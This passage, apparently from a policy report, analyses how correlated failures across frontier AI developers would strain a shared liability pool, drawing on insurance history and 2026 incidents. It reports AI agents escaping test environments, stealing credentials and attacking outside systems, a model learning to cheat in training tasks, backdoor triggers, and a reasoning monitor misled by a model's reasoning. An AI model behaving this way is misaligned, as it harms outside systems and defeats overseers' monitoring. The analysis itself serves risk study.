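All of these losses were small. In the breach Anthropic considers its most serious, the model obtained passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Software that Mythos 5 published in another test ran on 15 outside systems. One developer could easily cover damages of this size, so a pool that pays only for catastrophes would never pay for them. There is no known case in which several developers caused large harm at once.

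The Irregular incidents therefore show that frontier developers have common causes of failure, but they can't be used to estimate β, which concerns catastrophes. A common cause of small accidents might not cause large ones. The developers had also removed some safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behavior. But companies give outside testers their newest models, often with reduced safeguards, so a shared testing firm handles several developers' models when they are most dangerous. An error by such a firm could do more harm as the models become better at hacking.

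Liability rules would decide who pays for a supplier's mistake. Under Trout's rule, only the developer is liable for a catastrophe, so four members of the pool would pay for an error like Irregular's. Leaving the supplier liable would not help much after a catastrophe, because a firm that has raised $80 million could cover less than 0.3 percent of a $30 billion loss.

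## When a shared flaw becomes several catastrophes at once

Irregular's error reached four developers without causing a catastrophe at any of them. A pool of developers runs short of money only if a shared flaw leads to very large claims against several members at about the same time, and most shared flaws do not.

### From a flaw to a claim

The pool model treats the common-cause share, β, as a single number. Four conditions lie behind it, and the probability of each assumes that the ones before it hold:

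- Presence (F): a dangerous flaw exists at several members.
- Trigger (T): something sets off the flaw at several members before they fix it.
- Harm (C): the result is catastrophic at each of those members.
- Liability (L): courts make each of them pay.

Multiplying the four gives the yearly chance of a shared catastrophe. Dividing by p, each member's yearly chance of a catastrophe that it must pay for, gives the share:

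β = (F × T × C × L) / p

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous shared flaw is always present (F = 1). Each year there is a 10 percent chance that something triggers it at several members, a 1 percent chance that the harm is then catastrophic at each, and a 50 percent chance that courts then make them all pay. The product is 0.05 percent a year, so if p is 1 percent, β is 5 percent. In the example of six companies and $30 billion catastrophes, about $115 million a year would then go unpaid on average. If the companies halved T by repairing flaws faster, the figure would fall to about $78 million. (Like the common-shock model, the formula treats "several" as "all".)

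If six companies share a flaw and each has a 1 in 100 chance that the harm will be catastrophic, the chance that all six suffer a catastrophe depends on how closely their outcomes are linked. It is one in a trillion if the outcomes are independent, but 1 in 100 if the same circumstances decide all six. A flaw that does enormous damage through one model will probably do a lot through a similar one, so the true figure is likely to be much closer to 1 in 100. Courts are also likely to treat companies alike if they have made the same mistake.

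Most of the evidence concerns whether different developers' models share flaws. Their models make correlated errors and share some forms of misbehavior, but researchers have measured this only for flaws that do little damage. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about what triggers shared flaws. There is no evidence on the harm that would result because, as Trout notes, no rare and severe AI accident has happened yet. No court has decided who pays for such an accident, for the same reason.

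### A stolen model

If thieves copy one company's model and use it to attack a power grid, the pool faces one loss. The company cannot recall the copy, so a single theft could lead to several disasters over the years, but all the claims would be against the same member. Under ordinary negligence rules, victims would have to show that the member had guarded the model carelessly to hold it liable. Strict liability would remove that requirement.

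Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes theft as a risk that grows as models become more capable. The company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that hold its models, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

An intruder could steal models from several developers if they all used the same faulty software. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's programmers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time, so the released versions stayed vulnerable for months. A thief who stole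 several models this way might still do all the damage with the best one.

### An accident inside one company

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, according to Fortune (2026). If the damage had been catastrophic, a pool would have faced one loss, though possibly with many claimants. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. This is an accumulation of possible claims against one member, which the other members could help pay.

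A disaster might leave the pool's members with less money to pay for it. American reactor owners realized after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other", because one owner's accident had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Trout expects the same of AI and warns that one disaster could make the industry shrink or collapse. Several developers depend on investors, who might withdraw just as the pool called for an assessment.

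Trout also imagines a founder who is sure a new system is safe, ignores the few outsiders who disagree, and releases it. Each additional developer raises the odds that someone makes this mistake. These misjudgments are separate, so a larger pool would have more accidents of this kind but also more members to pay for each one.

### Misuse of a weak model

Some jailbreaks that work on one developer's model also work on other developers' models. But a criminal group planning a single attack needs only one model that will help. If six developers' models share a weakness, the group will probably use only the most capable or the cheapest, so the shared flaw produces one loss for the pool.

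Shared weaknesses can make a disaster less likely when an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. Suppose each of six models has a 10 percent chance of having an exploitable weakness. The chance that at least one model is vulnerable is 47 percent if the weaknesses are independent, and 10 percent if either all six models have the weakness or none does. But a shared weakness is harder to close off. An attacker blocked by one company can turn to the next, so the danger lasts until the slowest company has fixed its model.

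The pool can face several losses if a method of exploiting the flaw becomes public and many groups use it before the companies respond. The number of disasters then depends on the number of attackers, and the number of members facing claims depends on which models the attackers choose. Two groups that each choose one of six models at random will pick different companies five times out of six. If both want the strongest model, one company will face both claims.

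### A compromised supplier

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes an AI-enabled attack that spreads through a shared vendor as a loss that could be severe but still insurable. The article is about ordinary businesses and their policies. An attack on a vendor that serves AI developers is more dangerous for a pool that insures them, especially if the intruder tampers with the developers' training data.

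A hidden trigger planted in several companies' models comes closest to the all-or-nothing shock in the pool model. The intruder could set it off in every affected model on the same day, leaving the companies no time to learn from one another. The pool would then face many losses, provided that the trigger had survived each company's filtering and training and that the attacker wanted more than one disaster, as a hostile government might but a thief after money might not.

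A supplier's honest mistake is less likely than a deliberate attack to cause simultaneous losses, because nobody chooses when the losses occur. Irregular's error led to breaches spread over months. Anthropic has since found a fourth breach of its own, from January 2026, in tests Irregular built. It had missed this breach because its first search did not cover every test that had internet access. Developers had time to act between breaches but did not, because nobody had noticed the first one.

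### Similar misbehavior in similarly trained models

OpenAI and Anthropic both blame part of the summer's misbehavior on their reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A model can sometimes earn a high score on a badly designed task by cheating, and may then learn to cheat.

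Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 of its own environments that were open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's released models behaved as badly. The experiment supports the idea that one kind of training defect can produce similar behavior at different companies. But it used only Anthropic's model and environments, so it cannot show what caused OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of this behavior.

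Such defects are common enough that several developers could have them. When Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month in April 2026 to check them, it found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use, ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that did not work.

The pool would probably face several losses from this kind of flaw, spread over months or years, because each company's models work for different customers and would meet dangerous situations at different times. The flaw's severity would also vary, even between one company's models. Anthropic reported that in its simulation of a hacking test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way in about 30 percent of cases.

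Two things could bring the losses closer together in time. An outside event, such as a financial panic, could put many companies' models under the same pressure in the same week. Models could also learn to hide a dangerous tendency until acting on it would succeed, so there might be no small failures to warn anybody. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents in its four incidents.

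### Whether the warnings of 2026 came in time

Warnings matter most for flaws that cause trouble at random moments. Suppose a shared flaw gives each of six companies a 10 percent chance of a disaster in a year. If nobody reacts to the first disaster, the chance that at least one of the other five has one within the following year is 41 percent. That chance falls to 12 percent if they all fix the flaw within three months, and to 2 percent if they all fix it within two weeks.

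The events of July 2026 show how fast developers can react to a competitor's failure. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that this had already happened. OpenAI told the public the next day. Two days later, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and halted all its hacking tests. It had found three breaches by the end of July 24.

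However, the warning came too late to prevent the breaches that Anthropic found. It also did not stop a test that involved both companies' models. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between July 25 and 28, after OpenAI's announcement and after Anthropic had halted its own tests. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Once its security staff raised the alarm, it ended every run within an hour.

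The companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks began, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the pause followed the incident. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and had restarted most of them by the end of August.

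Despite the first warning, OpenAI had a second failure in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape onto the live internet. OpenAI expects it may have to pause again, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

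These pauses are weak evidence about T. They show that a developer can react to a rival's public failure within days, which should make it less likely that a flaw of the random kind strikes several companies. But no catastrophe was under way, so nobody knows whether the pauses prevented one. They also affected training, testing and internal use. Pausing a product that customers already relied on would mean withdrawing a paid service because a rival's had failed, and no developer has yet faced that choice.

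Nothing obliges the other developers to respond, either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary.

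The remedies may spread to other developers more easily than the pauses. Anthropic now asks outside firms testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, state which targets are off limits, and monitor the models as they work. A testing firm that adopts these practices for Anthropic may well keep them for its other clients.

A safeguard that several developers adopt can become a shared weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI both have monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that its new one would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's separate tool for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials have acknowledged open questions about monitoring a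 model's reasoning.

### One disaster with several defendants

Several members can also be at fault for the same disaster. Attackers might divide their work among three companies' models so that no company sees the whole plan, or agents from different developers might jointly cause an accident while working for the same customer. If the damage is $30 billion, the pool in the six-company example could pay for all of it, but it could pay for only a third of three separate disasters of that size.

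Estimating β by counting the members sued would therefore overstate the danger to the pool. The legal process would be harder than after a nuclear accident, however, because Trout's rule that only the developer is liable works best when there is one developer. With three developers, a court or a statute must decide how to divide the damages. Some American states let victims collect the full amount from any defendant that contributed to an indivisible harm, and leave the defendants to divide the cost among themselves. Others limit each defendant to its own share, so victims lose money if a defendant cannot pay.

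### One ruling that reaches every developer

Asbestos manufacturers sold insulation for decades before many of the workers who breathed its fibers fell ill. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against several manufacturers for failing to warn an insulation worker of the danger. He had used many companies' products since the 1930s, and nobody could tell whose dust had made him ill, so the court allowed him to hold them jointly responsible. Hundreds of thousands of people later made claims, and dozens of companies went bankrupt, including Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, which filed in 1982.

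The manufacturers had made similar decisions over many years, and when the courts changed their view, the resulting debts fell due together. A warning helps little in such a case, because a company that changes its product the day after the ruling still owes for what it sold before.

AI developers could face something similar if a court ruled it negligent to release a model without testing it for a particular danger. Every developer that had skipped the test could be sued for harm its earlier models had already caused. Slow and widespread harms fit this pattern better than sudden disasters. Trout mentions a growing number of cases in which chatbots gradually reinforced users' delusions. If courts blamed a common design, thousands of people might sue several companies within a few years. Most claims would be modest, but the total could be very large.

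A pool that covers only sudden catastrophes would owe nothing for such claims, although its members would have less money left to pay an assessment. For the catastrophes it does cover, a statute like the Price-Anderson Act could remove much of the surprise by fixing the liability rules in advance. The statute would do little to lower β, because a clear rule makes companies pay for separate accidents as well as shared ones.

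## How insurers have fared with losses from one cause

Insurers have paid for several disasters in which one cause produced many claims. Most of the policyholders had done nothing to cause the disaster, so these are cases of accumulation, and they show little about what happens when members of a liability pool fail together. They do show how insurers behave after an unexpected loss, which matters because a pool of AI developers built on the nuclear model would rely on commercial insurers for its first layer of coverage.

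### Terrorism after September 2001

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Trout, the 2001 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion, more than for any earlier event.

Claims from the September 11 attacks depleted insurers' capital. Many responded by excluding terrorism, and others charged far more for cover and offered less of it, even for risks unrelated to terrorism. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Governments later created their own schemes to fill the gap.

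Buyers therefore lost cover when they had most reason to want it. A mutual of AI developers that bought reinsurance one year at a time could also lose its cover after a first disaster. A statutory assessment like the nuclear one would stay in force, because members could not decline to renew it.

### Lockdowns and business interruption

Business-interruption insurance replaces the income a firm loses while it cannot operate, usually after physical damage such as a fire. In 2020, governments closed huge numbers of undamaged businesses at once. Insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and Trout notes that many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. Britain's Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in a test case, *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), but most American courts sided with the insurers.

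In May 2020, the insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London forecast that the pandemic would cost insurers worldwide about $107 billion in claims that year. This early estimate covered many kinds of insurance, and was less than 1% of the $16 trillion that Friedman gives as the pandemic's cost to the United States alone. Lloyd's also expected insurers to lose $96 billion on their investments. The pandemic both raised their claims and reduced the money they had to pay them, and a pool of AI developers could face the same combination.

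Life insurers routinely model epidemics, and European rules make them hold capital against one. Trout finds that they came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and computer failures, had not priced a pandemic into their policies and did much worse. Their claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to criminals exploiting public anxiety and the sudden move to remote work.

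### NotPetya and the Merck dispute

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and destroyed data at companies around the world. The American government blamed the Russian military and put the damage at more than $10 billion. Trout puts the insured loss at $3 billion.

The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance for losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts by governments. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, finding that the exclusion was meant for military action. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

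A pool's insurers might argue that an attack was an act of war, and so refuse to pay when the pool most needed their money. A hostile government is one of the few attackers that might want to trigger a hidden flaw in several developers' models on the same day. If the pool's first layer of coverage excluded acts of war, victims could wait years for a court to decide whether the exclusion applied.

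Insurers also learned from NotPetya that they had covered cyberattacks without meaning to. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, trace the term "silent cyber" to the years after the attack. It refers to cyberattack losses under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to state, by 2020, whether they covered cyber losses.

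American cyber insurers paid out 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, a smaller share than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout takes this as evidence that cyber insurers had priced large attacks well. That evidence is limited because the ratio covers only cyber policies, while Merck's NotPetya claim and others like it went to property insurers.

### The CrowdStrike outage

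On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Parametrix, a firm that analyzes outages for insurers, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Trout estimates the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Early reports found no large rise in premiums afterward.

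Of the four events, this one most resembles the failure of an AI model, because one supplier's mistake reached thousands of customers within hours. It was also the mildest for insurers. The mistake was easy to identify and customers could reverse it, although often only by repairing each machine by hand. If a model had given bad advice for six months, fixing the model would not undo the losses.

### What insurers saw coming

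Trout concludes that insurers do well with "known unknowns", risks they recognize but cannot measure, and badly with risks that never occurred to them. Nuclear insurance is the best example of the first kind. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the leading government study of the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

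Insurers have succeeded partly by limiting how much they promised to cover. After inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little or no more cover today than it did in 1957. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers' profits also depend on exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Cyberattacks so far have been much smaller than the ones insurers worry about, such as a 2015 scenario in which an attack on the American power grid cost about $1 trillion over five years. Insurers have shown that they can price the cyber losses they agree to cover, but they have not yet had to pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

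Insurers already recognize correlated AI failure as an uncertain risk and discuss it constantly. That should help them avoid repeating their mistake with terrorism, which they covered without charging for it. They may still not recognize where the losses would fall. Life insurers were familiar with pandemic risk in 2020, yet the pandemic surprised cyber insurers.

### AI exclusions in 2026

Some insurers have begun to withdraw from AI risks before a catastrophe, whereas they withdrew from terrorism risks after one. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard policy language that most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers injuries, property damage or defamation arising out of generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage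 Fight*. A narrower one leaves physical harm covered.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how quickly AI exclusions spread. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, as the news site The Information first reported. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year.

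An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to apply its exclusion. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that a softening market, in which insurers compete harder for customers, makes them reluctant to exclude AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers it would recommend clients go elsewhere if they excluded AI.

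Most AI losses would therefore still fall on policies that do not mention AI. In a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, said that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is in such "silent" cover. The company sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell it. However, the insurance broker Aon gives a similar share.

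RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) drew on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation dominated the incidents, and the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. RAND also identified five mechanisms through which AI losses could accumulate across different lines of insurance. Losses accumulated across lines after the September 11 attacks, when property, aviation, life and workers' compensation insurers all received claims. A faulty medical model could similarly lead to injury claims against its maker, negligence claims against clinics and lawsuits against company directors. An insurer that sold all three kinds of policy might not notice that all three depended on the same model.

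### The largest limits on offer

Some insurers do sell policies written for AI. The table compares the largest reported limits with the $30 billion catastrophe from the six-company example.

| Cover | Limit | Share of a $30 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, an AI insurance specialist | $25 million | 0.08% |
| Munich Re, a reinsurer | $50 million | 0.17% |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million | 0.17% |
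| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, as reported in 2025 | About $300 million | 1% |
| Required private cover for one nuclear site | $500 million | 1.7% |

OpenAI, one of the most valuable companies in the world, had less cover for emerging AI risks than each nuclear site must have for an accident. According to George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, the largest developers would like to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it. But he told the Wall Street Journal that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

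Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in share-offering documents published on October 26, 2026. It said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. Companies going public have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is still informative, because it matches what brokers and insurers say and because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it.

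Insurers hesitate partly because they cannot inspect what they would be covering. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, reported by CSIS, found that insurers cannot properly evaluate the most capable models because developers restrict access to them. AI losses also vary widely, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a discount to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. A mutual owned by developers would have better access to the models, although competitors might be unwilling to show them to one another.

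Developers without enough insurance plan to use their own money. Anthropic drew on internal funds for the copyright settlement, and OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The same money would back a developer's promise to a pool.

### The case that a market will form

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from a small start to a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. They also argue that AI liability should be treated in separate categories, and that difficulty in insuring one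 kind of AI harm need not make it hard to insure bodily injury or property damage.

Insurers have filed many more exclusions than they appear to be using, and new insurers have entered the market. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

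*Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) finds that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies currently leave organizations exposed to significant AI harms. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow into a large business. It also takes seriously Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's criticism that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to make their clients more secure.

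Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary AI liability, such as a chatbot's false statement or a faulty hiring tool. These losses are frequent enough to give insurers data, and a low limit covers many of them. Cyber insurance is a much weaker precedent for catastrophes, because cyber insurers excluded them or covered them only up to low limits. A market for AI cover could grow to the size of the cyber market and still exclude the losses that people propose a pool to cover.

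### One model and thousands of customers

Most writing on correlated AI losses takes the perspective of an insurer whose clients use AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports Kevin Kalinich of Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a full claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and rarely more than $120 million. But if 4,000 of these businesses use the same AI model and a fault in it causes a full claim at all of them, the insurer owes $4 billion, or 40 years of ordinary claims. Adding more clients would not help if the same share of them used that model.

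CSIS, Gallagher Re, and Leung and colleagues all argue that AI losses could be correlated. CSIS observes that insurers assume losses are roughly independent, an assumption that fails when thousands of unrelated companies build on a handful of models. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurer's point that a hurricane has boundaries in space and time, while a flaw in a popular model could cause losses across industries and countries at once. Covering clients in another region would do little to reduce that risk.

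Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements about their cover. They found that insurers explicitly cover some of the threats, including inaccurate output and models that become less accurate over time. They regard dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build, as the only new problem for insurability. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen similarly thinks that insurers can manage errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures affecting many organizations at once are much harder to insure.

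### What carries over to a pool of developers

In a pool of developers, the same fault counts as a loss for only one member. A company in the six-company example could pay the full $4 billion without help.

The developer might owe far less than its customers lost. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says that other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If each of the 4,000 customers paid $20,000 a year, they could recover at most $80 million of their $4 billion in losses. The customers and their insurers would bear nearly all of the loss, and the pool would have nothing to pay. A pool would matter most for people who never agreed to the terms, such as patients or neighbors, because the terms do not bind them.

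A statute could change who pays, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents. If Congress made developers solely liable for AI catastrophes, as Trout proposes, exclusions in ordinary policies would do little harm to victims, and insurers could commit more money to covering developers. The AI exclusions of 2026 came without such a rule, so they would leave many victims of an AI catastrophe with less protection.

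CSIS doubts that the Price-Anderson Act suits AI because a reactor accident happens at one known site, while AI is part of millions of business processes run by tens of thousands of companies. This objection is stronger against a pool of AI users than against a pool of developers, which regulators could identify as easily as reactor owners. But even with a pool of developers, someone would have to decide whether thousands of errors over several months, traced to one model, count as one event for triggering payment.

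Accumulation can threaten the developers' pool when a loss is too large for it to cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, of which the pool of six could pay only $30 billion, even if a single member were responsible. Accumulation can also threaten the pool through shared insurers. The companies that insure developers may also insure their customers, so a disaster at one developer could use up the capital that the other developers' cover depends on, much as the September 11 claims made insurance scarcer for businesses far from the attacks.

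Companies that insure AI developers' customers also face the risk of correlated losses. Spreading their clients among several developers' models may not protect them, because models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. If the models' catastrophic failures also coincided, an insurer that had divided its clients this way would still receive most of its claims at once, and the developers would owe damages at the same time.

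## Pool designs that allow for shared failure

A pool of frontier developers cannot choose only members whose failures are unrelated, because it needs nearly all the developers. Its designers can still plan for shared failures by capping what the pool pays, raising more money, asking a government to cover the excess, or trying to make such failures rarer. In the six-company example, where each member can pay $5 billion toward a $30 billion catastrophe, the pool leaves an average of $44 million a year unpaid if failures are independent and $186 million if the common-cause share, β, is 10 percent.

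### Caps on what the pool pays

An event limit caps the total a pool pays for one event or one class of events. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures utilities against damage to their own nuclear plants, has one for terrorism. NEIL (2025) aims to hold enough money for two losses at the full policy limit. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, its chief financial officer, Jim Smith, put the amount needed at $6.4 billion for any two ordinary losses, such as fires or tornadoes, within twelve months, according to Electricity Forum. For terrorism, NEIL would pay only $3.2 billion, plus whatever it could get from reinsurers and the federal government.

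A single $3.2 billion limit still applies to all terrorist damage at every insured plant in the twelve months after the first damage. Constellation, whose reactors would owe about $3.5 billion of a full nuclear assessment, describes the limit in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts.

Accidental fires at different plants are mostly independent, so a mutual that can pay for two in a year is unlikely to face a third. Terrorists could attack five plants in one day, so a mutual cannot rely on several losses in one year being unlikely. NEIL counts all terrorist attacks within twelve months together under a single limit, so it does not have to prove that they are connected. The plant owners bear any loss above that limit. If attacks caused a $3.2 billion loss at each of three plants and no reinsurer paid, the owners would recover a third of their losses. In a liability pool,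 the shortfall would instead leave members of the public without full compensation.

The members of Oil Insurance Limited (OIL), a Bermuda mutual for energy companies, have changed its limit on payments for a single event several times since one storm season hit many of them together. In 2005, that limit was $1 billion, and members had to repay OIL's losses over five years, according to Program Business' *Oil Insurance Ltd. Ratings Placed On Watch Negative*. Hurricane Katrina alone cost OIL $1 billion. Insurance Journal's *S&P Affirms OIL’s ‘A-‘ Rating, Off CreditWatch; Outlook Stable* (2005) reports that the board raised that year's premiums by about $800 million because of Katrina, then charged a $900 million supplement for Hurricane Rita. The rating agency S&P left OIL's credit rating unchanged.

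OIL's experience is encouraging for a pool whose members fail together. It lost $2.8 billion in a year to storms that struck many members at once, and could still ask those members for $1.7 billion. The oil companies had wells elsewhere in the world, and high oil prices probably helped. After an AI disaster, Google could fall back on its other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to fall back on. OIL also capped its payouts, which left much of the damage with others. Hart Energy puts the offshore industry's losses from Katrina at about $5 billion, five times OIL's $1 billion cap.

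OIL then cut its limit to $500 million per event. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reports that OIL later raised the limit to $750 million, first for events other than Atlantic storms and then for those storms too, and began to rate storm risk separately. Shareholders approved a "top up pool", in which members who wanted more storm cover could share the extra risk among themselves, according to Business Insurance (2007). Oil Insurance Limited (2011) announced separate limits for storms and for everything else. By 2015, the limit was still $750 million for Atlantic storms but $1.2 billion for other events, according to Oil Insurance Limited's *OIL Announces an Increase in per Occurrence Limits to $400 Million* (2014). Oil Insurance Limited (2017) announced that it would stop covering offshore storm damage in the Gulf of Mexico from 2018, because fewer and fewer members wanted the cover.

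In twelve years, the mutual went from treating a Gulf storm like any other loss to refusing offshore storm cover there. Its members could do this because storm cover had become optional. Developers with the same freedom might drop cover for shared flaws and keep it for separate accidents. A statute that made membership compulsory would also have to stop the pool from excluding shared losses.

The effect of an event limit on victims depends on whether each company still owes the losses the pool doesn't cover. Suppose the six-company pool caps its payments for a shared catastrophe at $15 billion instead of $30 billion. If all six companies fail, each pays $2.5 billion through the pool. If each must also pay its own victims the other $2.5 billion, the victims still receive $30 billion, because the failed companies are the pool's only source of money. If the cap also ends the companies' liability,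 the victims receive $15 billion less.

When a flaw strikes only three of the six companies, the cap costs victims money under either rule. The three unharmed companies pay $7.5 billion instead of $15 billion, so the unpaid loss rises from $60 billion to at least $67.5 billion. The cap therefore mainly protects members that escape the flaw. That might be reasonable if it persuades companies to join, but it makes the pool less useful in a partly shared failure, when the unharmed members' money matters most.

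A limit also gives the pool and victims a reason to dispute what counts as one event. If one testing firm's error led four developers to cause catastrophes over several months, the pool would pay victims less by counting them as one event instead of four. NEIL's twelve-month rule avoids part of this dispute, but someone must still decide whether an attack was terrorism.

### Larger promises from members

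If every member doubles its promise to $10 billion, the pool can pay for two catastrophes in a year, as NEIL aims to do. The table shows the average yearly unpaid loss for several pool sizes. It assumes members can still pay what they promised after causing a catastrophe themselves.

| Pool | Promise per member | Unpaid at β = 0 | Unpaid at β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $5 billion | $44 million | $186 million |
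| $60 billion | $10 billion | $0.6 million | $120 million |
| $90 billion | $15 billion | under $0.01 million | $90 million |
| $180 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $0 |

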